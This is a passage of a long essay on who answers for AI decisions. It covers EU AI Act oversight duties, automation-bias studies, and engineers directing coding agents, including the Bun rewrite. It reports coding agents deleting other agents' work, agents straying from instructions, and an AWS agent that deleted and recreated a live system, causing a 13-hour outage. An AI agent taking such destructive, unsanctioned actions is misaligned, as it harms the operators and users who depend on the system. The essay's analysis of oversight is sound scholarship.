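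Since February 2025, providers and deployers have also had a related duty concerning their staff's AI literacy (the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly). They originally had to ensure a sufficient level as best they could. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so they must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

### What the Act asks of an engineer

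The Act gives an employed engineer no duties of her own. The obligations fall on her employer, as do the fines, which can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching the main provider and deployer duties. Providers and deployers can also be individuals, so a self-employed engineer who sells a high-risk system, or uses one in her work, has the full set of obligations herself.

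The employer still needs engineers to do the work, including writing the assessment of human oversight measures that a provider's technical documentation must contain. The provider must also have an accountability framework that assigns responsibilities to managers and staff. No one has to seal the assessment, and no board can withdraw the author's licence if it is careless, though if she belongs to a professional body, its code still applies to her. Missouri could hold Jack Gillum personally responsible for the Hyatt Regency's structure, but the Act makes a company responsible.

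The overseer has no personal duties under the Act either, although this may not protect her from blame. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A provider could write instructions that no busy person could follow and later point out that she had not followed them. She would then be what Madeleine Elish called a moral crumple zone, and the instructions would be a written record of what she should have done.

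### The ironies of automation

These rules protect people only if overseers can do what Article 14 is meant to enable them to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt that they can in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they think operators are unreliable, but designers also make mistakes, which can cause serious operating problems. She added that designers leave operators with whatever they could not work out how to automate, which is an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks.

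Two of the remaining tasks are monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without practice, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Taking over after a failure may also require more skill than normal operation. Laboratory studies had found that even motivated people cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

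Bainbridge also thought that if a computer has a job because it decides faster or better than a person, the person cannot check each decision as it happens. The person can only decide whether the result looks acceptable, using judgment that the designers had already considered inferior.

The paper concerns continuous processes such as chemical production, and some of it applies less well to hiring. A recruiter can read one application at a time and take time to decide without risking an accident. But if she spends two years approving scores, she may lose her ability to recognize promising but unusual applications, which the company needs her to notice.

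### Complacency and bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments in "Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (2010). They found that automation complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They missed many more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They detected the failures well when watching the gauges was their only task.

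Automation bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the system did not report it, or to follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students who flew a simulated aircraft with an imperfect automated aid missed about two in five of the events it failed to report. Students without the aid, who had to read the instruments themselves, missed almost none of the same events.

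The review found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Practice did not overcome complacency, training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and teams could be biased as well as individuals. These findings raise doubts about Article 14(4), which relies on overseers remaining aware of automation bias, and about the two-person rule in Article 14(5). Experiencing automation failures in training may still help. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, people who had seen the automation fail during training checked it more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail, though they still did not check everything.

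Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. The Act makes providers responsible for this awareness, but much of the bias comes from the workplace, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias. This seems practical, since a standard is easier to revise than an act.

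### Recruiters, lenders and a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which involved 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. They measured how many sums each applicant could do in five minutes, and how much of a loan each would repay when free to keep the money. They then trained two kinds of AI model to predict the results. The *generic* models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The *fair* models left out gender and nationality.

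Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. One group had no AI, one had the fair AI and one had the generic AI. Those with AI saw which applicant it recommended and the grade it gave each one. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 percent of the time. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals followed the two AIs to the same extent. They rated the generic AI as no less fair than the other, although they had read a warning about it.

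The professionals did not follow either AI very closely. A conference paper from the same project, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The team therefore calls this algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to take a machine's advice, instead of automation bias. But this reluctance did not protect applicants, because it was no stronger when the advice was discriminatory.

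The AI did not improve their choices either. The table shows the average result for the applicants the professionals chose and for those the AI recommended.

| | Sums done by the person hired | Points repaid on a 100-point loan |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Professionals with generic AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Generic AI's recommendation | 64.8 | 119.8 |
| Professionals with fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
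| Fair AI's recommendation | 61.2 | 114.9 |

Professionals working without AI did no better than chance. The AI's lead is probably overstated, since the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants. The setting was also artificial. Recruiters normally know more than six facts about an applicant, and they can be sued for discrimination. In the experiment, following the generic AI paid better than following the fair one, so the professionals had a small financial incentive to discriminate. Some employers create similar incentives. The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, who put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

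### Experiments with stronger effects

People in other experiments followed AI much more closely. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an AI without racial preferences. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90 percent of the time. The AI's advice sometimes influenced even people who thought it was poor.

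It is unclear why participants in these two studies behaved so differently. The European professionals might have resisted because they knew hiring or lending, or because they had seen the AI's preferences set out in a table. A regulator cannot assume that overseers will generally trust AI too much or too little. Reliance seems to depend on the people, the task and the display.

The AI Act depends on training to help people oversee AI. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. One group got correct advice on every case, and the other got advice with deliberate errors on three. The first group scored about 85 percent and the second about 73 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and had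 no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone. But it does suggest that 20 hours of training is not enough for doctors to reliably spot a chatbot's mistakes.

The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better of the two when that was the AI, and to do better when it was the person. This suggests that reviewers add most on tasks they can do well themselves, an ability that North Carolina's guidance also requires of engineers who seal AI-assisted work.

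### How selective an overseer must be

A simple calculation shows why it is hard to improve on a fairly accurate system. Suppose a tool answers yes or no and is right a share *a* of the time. The overseer reverses a wrong answer with probability *h* and a right answer with probability *f*. The share of correct final decisions is then

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*.

This is higher than *a* only if *h*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the tool is right 90 percent of the time, the overseer must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, and if it is right 99 percent of the time, more than 99 times as likely. An overseer who catches half the errors of the 90 percent tool but also reverses one in ten of its correct answers would lower its accuracy to 86 percent.

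The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but they often aren't. Shutting down a pump unnecessarily wastes a little electricity, while failing to shut it down may flood a street. If a missed error does a hundred times as much harm as a needless reversal, the overseer of the 90 percent tool is worth having as long as the share of wrong answers she reverses is at least 0.09 times the share of right answers she reverses, which is an easy condition to meet. Human oversight is therefore easiest to justify where stopping or asking for a second look does little harm. It is harder to justify where a needless reversal does about as much harm as a missed error, such as when a lender chooses between two applicants for one loan.

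The same calculation shows that a high rate of reversals does not prove that oversight is working. If a company reports that its recruiters overrule the program in 15 percent of cases, that is good news only if they overrule it when it is wrong.

### The case against relying on a reviewer

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that staff could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required staff involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also thought the policies could do harm, because an agency can more easily use a faulty algorithm if it can say that a human makes the final decision, and front-line workers then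 take the blame for a tool that managers chose.

He proposed "institutional oversight". An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using it at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it relied on would work. The public could then review the justification, and it would need democratic approval before the agency could go ahead.

This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, a considerable improvement. It is less suitable for private firms because a vote on every hiring program would be impractical, though a regulator could still ask for the evidence. Institutions can also fail to supervise, as the FAA did when it delegated most of the checking of Boeing's MCAS-equipped aircraft to Boeing. A committee that meets once a quarter also cannot intervene when a pump must be stopped immediately.

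Institutions can see patterns of bias that no individual reviewer could. Someone who made 12 choices could not distinguish the 54 percent preference for women in the Joint Research Centre's experiment from chance. A company would need about 1,100 choices between otherwise similar men and women to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference at the usual level of statistical significance. The AI Act's logging rules could supply such data, although a deployer would have to analyse the logs.

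The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises a Joint Research Centre study, likewise calls for moving from individual oversight to an integrated system. Its suggestions include monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving staff guidance on when to override the AI. The full report also recommends reviewing overrides, because professionals sometimes used them to favour applicants like themselves.

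A lone reviewer may be useful for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the Act, also treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. A rejected applicant may want somebody to explain the decision and listen to her reply, which a monthly analysis of logs cannot do. A company that keeps a reviewer for this purpose should allow time for these conversations and should not count the reviewer as a safeguard against errors.

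### Which conditions the Act secures

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are more hopeful than Green. They argue that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They add that the design of the system, the choice of person and the workplace can all help or hinder oversight. They connect these conditions to moral responsibility, so it would also be unfair to blame an overseer who lacks power, knowledge or self-control.

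| Condition | What the Act provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the system | Means to override and stop it; authority from the deployer | Time to act, and whether managers accept overrides |
| Access to the facts | Understanding of limits; help in interpreting outputs | Patterns that appear only across many decisions |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias; "necessary support" | Workload, fatigue and competing tasks |
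| Fitting intentions | No specific rule | Conflicts between the employer's interests and the public's |

The Act does the most to secure overseers' power to intervene, because an inspector can check for a stop button and the right to override. It also does a fair amount to ensure that overseers have the necessary knowledge, though some of that knowledge is difficult to master. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an overseer protecting job candidates' fundamental rights cannot rely on the provider's statistical measures of fairness. She has to consider EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context and judges' intuition. Few recruiters could apply that law to each candidate's file.

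The Act does much less for self-control. Complacency research suggests that workload and competing tasks are among the main causes of failure, but the Act's only relevant requirement is "necessary support", which a deployer could meet by providing a help desk. The Act also does almost nothing about intentions. EU law protects employees who report breaches of the Act, but this protection doesn't cover an employee who only overrules the program more often than her manager likes.

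These gaps would matter less if someone had to show that the oversight worked. Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which could mean that the provider must test this with real people or that it must complete a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, argues for compulsory tests. It reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

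Testing for high-risk systems should at least measure *h* and *f*, the rates at which overseers reverse wrong and right answers. The provider could give ordinary recruiters a few hundred files, some with planted errors, and count how many of the errors they catch. Airports similarly add images of weapons to the X-ray pictures that security staff check. The planted errors also give people practice with failures they would otherwise rarely see.

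A single test before sale would not be enough, because people behave differently when they are watched. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a field experiment in which 450 remote workers sorted images with AI advice. Some of them knew that a human resources evaluator could see how often they followed the AI. They followed it about 14 percent less often than the other workers did, and their accuracy suffered. Recruiters in a provider's test might similarly reject advice in order to look independent. Deployers should therefore repeat the test during normal work, with the normal workload, and without telling staff which files contain the planted errors.

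An engineer who writes the oversight assessment for a provider could include these results and how many files per hour the recruiters reviewed. If recruiters catch the planted errors at ten files an hour but not at sixty, the provider should set a limit of ten in the instructions, which the deployer must then follow. That would give overseers some of the time that the Act does not guarantee them.

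## Engineers who direct coding agents

A software engineer may now have to answer for dozens of agents that write and revise code together faster than anyone could read it, whereas a recruiter who oversees a hiring program can review its recommendations one at a time. Researchers have begun to describe directing such agents as a separate job, under names such as *agentic engineer*, *orchestrator* and *developer-manager*. They generally agree that the engineer stays accountable for the result, but say less about what she must know or do to answer for it.

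### The proposed role

Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, gives the most detailed account. Mamdouh Alenezi, who works at Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, argues that the engineer's main product is changing from code to a supervised workflow of agents. She decides what the agents can see, which tools they may use, what they may change and when a person must step in. He compares the software engineer with the agentic engineer on fourteen dimensions, ranging from design patterns to mindset. These six bear most directly on responsibility:

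| | Software engineer | Agentic engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | Code for a feature | A supervised agent workflow |
| Life cycle | Specification to deployment, with a clear end | Constant experiment and no clear end, because the agents' behaviour drifts |
| Testing | Pass or fail | Statistical evaluation, sometimes with an AI model as the judge |
| Debugging | Find the faulty line | Find out why the agent chose a tool or where its reasoning went wrong |
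| Security | Defend the software against attack | Also guard against hidden instructions planted in what the agent reads |
| Accountability | Owns the code she designs, reviews, merges and deploys | Owns the outcome, the intent and the final review, but delegates the first draft |

Alenezi also explains why an engineer should not leave all her checking to the end. If a task takes *n* steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task correctly with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time per step would finish a 20-step task correctly only about 36 percent of the time. He treats this as a best case because errors can cascade, although an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better. The calculation is still a good argument for checkpoints along the way.

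Little evidence supports the comparison. Alenezi calls his paper a position paper and the fourteen dimensions an analytical scaffold that nobody has validated empirically.

Two other papers by the same author draw on existing research. In *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, Alenezi (2026) reviewed 23 studies and concluded that engineers own the "residual risk", the risk left after all the checks. The finding he considers perhaps the most consequential comes from an experiment with 151 developers, in which AI cut median completion time by 30.7 percent and other developers could later extend the code about as easily as code written without AI. The experiment measured speed and ease of maintenance, but it did not test whether engineers who own the residual risk manage it any better. In *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, Alenezi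 (2026) compares an engineer's work with AI to a manager's work with a team. He argues that an engineer's lasting value lies in specifying intent, judging critically and overseeing accountably, and offers nine propositions for other researchers to test.

*With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Betz and Penzenstadler, 2025) cites a small interview study in which software engineers saw themselves mainly as carrying out work and seldom as directing it. It also cites research suggesting that the ACM's code of ethics had no influence on ethical decisions about software. If that is right, telling engineers that they now own outcomes will probably not change much by itself.

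### The role beside responsible charge

The proposed role can be measured against responsible charge, the direct control and personal supervision that licensing law requires of an engineer who seals work. Most software work needs no licence, so the comparison concerns what the role would demand.

| | Responsible charge | Agentic engineer, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decisions | The engineer makes or approves the engineering decisions | The engineer sets goals, limits and acceptance criteria, and agents settle most of the details |
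| Involvement from the start | From conception to completion | Heavy at the specification and the final review, lighter in between |
| Ability to check | Must understand the work well enough to answer detailed questions | Owns the final review, but relies on tests and statistical evaluation |
| Power to reject | Must have it and use it | Has it, through permissions, approval steps and the final review |
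| Personal sanction | A board can revoke her licence | Only what her employer or a court may impose |

Under the proposals, engineers keep the power to reject work, and may find it even easier to use than before. When Daniel Duncan approved the two-rod change at the Hyatt Regency, a steel fabricator was waiting for his answer, whereas an engineer who rejects an agent's draft can have another within minutes. Engineers also stay involved early, since writing a precise specification is much closer to engineering than stamping a finished drawing.

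Engineers who direct coding agents give up some control over decisions. Suppose an engineer asks agents to add online payment to a water company's website. She chooses the payment provider and forbids the software to store card numbers. An agent then decides that the website should retry if the connection fails halfway through a payment, so some customers pay twice. An engineer in responsible charge would have had to recognise this as a decision and make or approve it, but one who only owns the outcome may not learn of it until customers complain.

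"Owns the outcome" also leaves open who can question and penalise the engineer. Alenezi maps the role onto skills and risk-management frameworks that employers can adopt voluntarily. An employer can dismiss a careless engineer, but she may be directing agents elsewhere a month later, whereas an engineer who loses a licence can't seal drawings for any firm in that state.

### How developers oversee agents

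Shipi Dhanorkar and two colleagues at Microsoft asked developers what they actually do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more, 12 used agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft. They described four kinds of oversight:

- They set limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing things it must never delete.
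- They planned the work with the agent and split it into pieces they could test separately.
- They watched the agent as it worked, though rarely, and usually with no more than a glance.
- They reviewed the finished work, which they talked about most.

Planning with the agent comes closest to responsible charge. One developer had learned not to let an agent work on a whole project unsupervised, because it would make an important technical choice in one part, forget it, and make a different choice a few hours later. Other developers told the agent which of several approaches to take, or wrote the central piece of code themselves.

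The reviews varied far more. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him or her to know exactly how the code worked. Others took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had done what its plan described, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for signs of trouble, or trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line and thought that they "looked legit", but could not have judged much of the code with so little knowledge of the language.

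Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce too much for anyone to inspect fully. They have a point, but a necessary shortcut can still be unsafe. The interviews also come from a small group of developers in well-resourced firms. These developers mostly gave agents small jobs that finished quickly, which probably explains why they watched the agents so little. Agents now work for much longer at a stretch, so a quick glance is likely to miss more.

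A larger survey followed in August 2026. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) invited 4,000 Microsoft developers to take a survey and analysed 331 replies to one question about what AI now let them do at work that they could not do before. Familiar work done faster was the answer from 45 percent, while 36.9 percent described work that had been out of reach and 12.4 percent described a new kind of work, such as directing agents, setting standards for them or building tools for them. Only 6.3 percent mentioned directing or supervising agents, but many more may do it without thinking of it as an answer to that question.

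In the replies, one of these developers described being the gatekeeper who takes responsibility for AI-generated work before it joins the team's code. Another, whose team had AI write more than 90 percent of its code, said the team acted as "a protective layer, as a manager of agents". A third was looking for ways to automate the testing and reviewing that now took up most of the day. Only 8.9 percent of those invited replied. AI models sorted the answers into themes, using categories that two of the researchers had reviewed and approved.

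Choudhuri and colleagues warn that an engineer who manages coding agents can become a "hollow orchestrator", who keeps the role but can no longer follow the work she approves. One respondent to their survey feared missing more of the AI's errors as their knowledge of the field became outdated, much as Lisanne Bainbridge expected would happen to plant operators. The survey did not measure anyone's judgment, so it shows that developers fear this decline but not how common it is.

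### More code for the same reviewers

Company records give a better idea of how much reviewing takes place. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it is merged, or accepted, into the main program.

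| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, though AI does not account for all of it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for company-wide changes, and reached a main estimate of a 1.46-fold rise.

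The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. If the medians are a fair guide, each reviewer faced roughly three and a half times as many changed lines.

The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code because the number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in the earlier period, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review, nine times as many. In both periods, around half of all pull requests got a human approval without a comment. The records can't show how carefully, if at all, the approvers read the code.

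At the company, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. For example, developers would have no reason to reverse a change that exposes customers' data until someone notices the exposure.

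*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 analysis of open-source projects at 224 organisations, found that a second person reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, although this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30 percent. Agents seem to have worsened some prolific contributors' existing habit of going without a second reviewer.

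AI can help reviewers as well as burden them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 percent of developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review. The results did not suggest that this solved the problem of review volume. A rule that senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes, such as Amazon's, identifies who approved each change but also gives senior engineers more to review.

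### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun is an extreme case of one engineer directing many agents. Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, mostly outside web browsers. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so he had an interest in the project's success.

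Sumner rewrote the program in Rust because of a long run of memory errors, in which it used memory it had already released or failed to release it. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, rejects many such errors. Sumner thought a small team would need a year to do the rewrite by hand. He did it with about 50 agent workflows that ran for 11 days in May 2026.

The work went roughly as follows:

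1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate patterns from one language to the other, and the model wrote the results up as a guide.
2. Agents worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read their conclusions and the guide.
3. Agents translated three files as a trial, then the other 1,445. Up to 64 worked at once. For each file one agent wrote the translation, two looked for faults and another made corrections.
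4. Nothing worked at first. Agents then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*
5. Agents kept correcting the new program to make it pass Bun's existing tests.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the workflows and read their output for problems. When he found one, he changed the process that had produced it and left the agents to correct the code.

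Sumner could not have read all the code himself. SmartBear, which sells code-review software, recommends reviewing no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, partly on the basis of a study of reviews at Cisco. At those speeds, reading 535,496 lines would take 1,070 to 1,785 hours, or 27 to 45 forty-hour weeks. Finishing within the 11 days would have taken 13 to 21 people reading for eight hours a day. These estimates use the length of the old program. Sumner describes the new version as adding over a million lines, which would nearly double the estimates. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and reading one minute's work at the recommended speeds would take between two and a half and four and a half hours.

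Several checks stood in for reading, and each has its own blind spots.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's compiler | Many memory errors | Mistakes of logic, and errors in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes its rules |
| Existing tests, with about a million individual checks | Changes in any behaviour the tests cover | Behaviour that nobody thought to test, including security holes |
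| Two AI reviewers comparing new code with old | Faulty translations, even ones that compile | Mistakes the model makes both as writer and as reviewer, and old faults copied faithfully |
| Staged release | Crashes and slowdowns in real use | Rare conditions, features that early users do not need, and attacks nobody has tried |

The AI reviewers did find serious faults. In one, the new code called a library to close a connection after a short delay but released the connection's memory immediately. The library would have used the released memory and then tried to release it again. The compiler had accepted this code. The reviewing agent received only the change and an instruction to assume it was wrong.

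Separating the writer from the reviewers is sensible because a reviewer that has not seen the writer's reasoning is less likely to be influenced by it. But the writer and reviewers were all the same model, and a second reviewer adds little when both tend to make the same mistake, as with two people checking a face match.

The staged release was unusual. On 19 July 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. Willison noted that this version was otherwise available only through Bun's test channel. Claude Code gave the new code a great deal of use, but one tool probably needs only some of Bun's features.

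Bun was also well suited to this method because the old program showed what the new one should do, and its tests were written in a third language, so they could run against both programs. An engineer who asks agents to build a new billing system has no old program or existing tests to check the result against.

Sumner comes closer to responsible charge than the reading time suggests. He made the main decisions, including to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, and he could have abandoned the project, which he had not expected to work. He had also written the first version of Bun himself. Because the new code followed the old so closely, he could probably have worked out answers to questions about most parts of it, which he could not have done with half a million lines written from scratch.

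### Writing down where autonomy ends

About two minutes after the main translation began, Sumner's agents started interfering with one another. They shared copies of the project, and some ran commands that set aside or deleted unfinished work, including other agents' work. He stopped the agents and banned those commands. The problem had not appeared in the three-file trial, probably because too few agents were working at once.

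Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want teams to set this boundary in advance by deciding what they may delegate to a system, with how much authority, under what oversight, and how control returns to people. They observe that developers often bury these decisions in instructions to the agent and in software settings, where nobody reviews them as requirements. They propose two documents.

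The first, the Agency Justification Record, asks whether the task needs an agent at all. A task is a good candidate if it meets most of six criteria:

1. Nobody can fix the steps or their order in advance.
2. The work involves interpreting free text or ambiguous information.
3. It requires acting on outside systems as well as producing text.
4. People can tell whether the work is going well before harm occurs.
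5. The team can limit the harm, for example with approval steps or reversible actions.
6. The team expects the agent to beat a simpler method by a stated margin, and says in advance how it will measure this.

Some facts count against an agent however many criteria the task meets, such as irreversible or high-stakes actions, or results that nobody can verify.

Arora and colleagues apply the six criteria to two examples. A system that coordinates hospital discharges meets all six, provided that it cuts delays and medication errors by at least 20 percent over 90 patient episodes. A system that comments on code changes fails four, so the researchers recommend a simpler program that uses a language model without giving it an agent's freedom. The discharge example shows that the rules need interpreting. Sending a patient home is high-stakes, so the system qualifies only because a clinician must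 approve the discharge.

By the same criteria, the Bun port would have been a borderline case. Sumner could check progress with the tests and discard the result, and he expected a large gain over a year of manual work. But the steps were fairly predictable, and the agents worked mainly within one project. The record's criteria are for deciding whether a task needs an agent's flexibility, which is a different question from whether people can check the result. The fourth and fifth criteria matter most for an engineer who has to answer for the work, and it would make sense to treat them as compulsory.

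If the team chooses an agent, the second document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, specifies the agent's purpose and stopping conditions, its authority, what it may remember, when it must hand over to a person, how the team will monitor it, and what the team must retest after an update. The policy divides authority into three tiers. The discharge system may read a patient's chart without asking, may draft instructions for a clinician to approve, and may never sign a discharge order.

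In the Bun port, writing and saving a single file would belong in the first tier, merging the finished rewrite in the second, and the commands that wiped out other agents' work in the third. A written policy would at least have prompted Sumner to ask which commands were dangerous, although whoever writes a policy can still miss one. Software that refuses to run third-tier commands is safer than a ban in the agents' instructions, which is what Sumner used. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues complained that an agent sometimes follows its instructions and sometimes goes off "on a tangent".

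Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners but have not yet tried the documents on a real project. They leave accountability to each organisation, so nobody has to sign either document. The policy would be more useful if a named engineer signed it and answered for the limits it sets, as an engineer answers for the settings of a protective relay.

### Whether owning the outcome is enough

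Many developers would say that nobody needs to read code if someone takes responsibility for what it does. Engineers already rely on compiler output that hardly any of them read. One developer in the interviews argued that if tests captured everything the product's designers wanted, a team could treat the code as a black box and have AI rewrite it whenever the requirements changed. Reading is also a weak safeguard when reviewers approve so many changes without comment. An engineer who answers for the outcome has a reason to spend her time on whichever check finds the most faults. For Bun, that was probably not a year of reading while known memory errors stayed in the product.

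A coding agent is only partly comparable to a compiler. A compiler translates a program that states exactly what to do, using fixed rules already tested on countless other programs, whereas an agent has to fill in what an incomplete request leaves out, such as what to do when a payment fails halfway. Somebody has to find out what the agent chose, and although tests that captured every requirement would solve this, writing them could be nearly as hard as writing the program.

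Judging engineers only by outcomes also delays accountability. Missouri's licensing board could have disciplined the Hyatt Regency engineers without waiting for the walkways to fall. An engineer judged only by outcomes can neglect every check and look competent until something goes wrong, and if she is lucky, her neglect may never be discovered. When something does go wrong, she may be unable to compensate the victims or even explain the fault to them. If her employer doubled her output target and left her no time to check, blaming her alone would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had limited control over.

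Someone also has to repair the code that agents write. One developer in the interviews spent quite a bit of time on a very small change, something like a font size, because an agent had written the code. The same delay in repairing software that controls pumps could let a street flood.

These objections show that an engineer must know which decisions could cause serious harm and have good evidence about each, but not that she must read every line. Reading a random sample can leave many faults undetected. Suppose a reviewer read 60 of Bun's 1,448 files, chosen at random, and found no serious fault. This would take about 44 to 74 hours if the files averaged 370 lines, as they did in the old program. If 5 percent of the files had a serious fault she would recognise, she would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finding none. The true share is therefore probably lower, but a share just below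 5 percent would still mean about 70 faulty files.

Sampling can therefore show her whether the agents' work is generally sloppy, but not whether it contains a rare and dangerous mistake. To look for such a mistake, she needs to choose what to read. She could read all the code that handles passwords, payments or deletion, and the sections where Rust's compiler relaxes its rules, and leave the rest to tests. She should also be able to answer a competent colleague's questions about the parts she chose, as California asks of an engineer who signs drawings.

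Checking agents' work takes time, and the engineer may not control how much she has. The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for merged pull requests but none for review. A manager who sets such a target is also deciding how closely people will check the work, and should have to say so in writing before the agents start.

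## Who answered for AI agents at Amazon and the AI laboratories

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, let a coding agent called Kiro change a live system. The system was then down for 13 hours. Amazon makes Kiro and offers it to other companies. Four people told the Financial Times about the incident, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper reported that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

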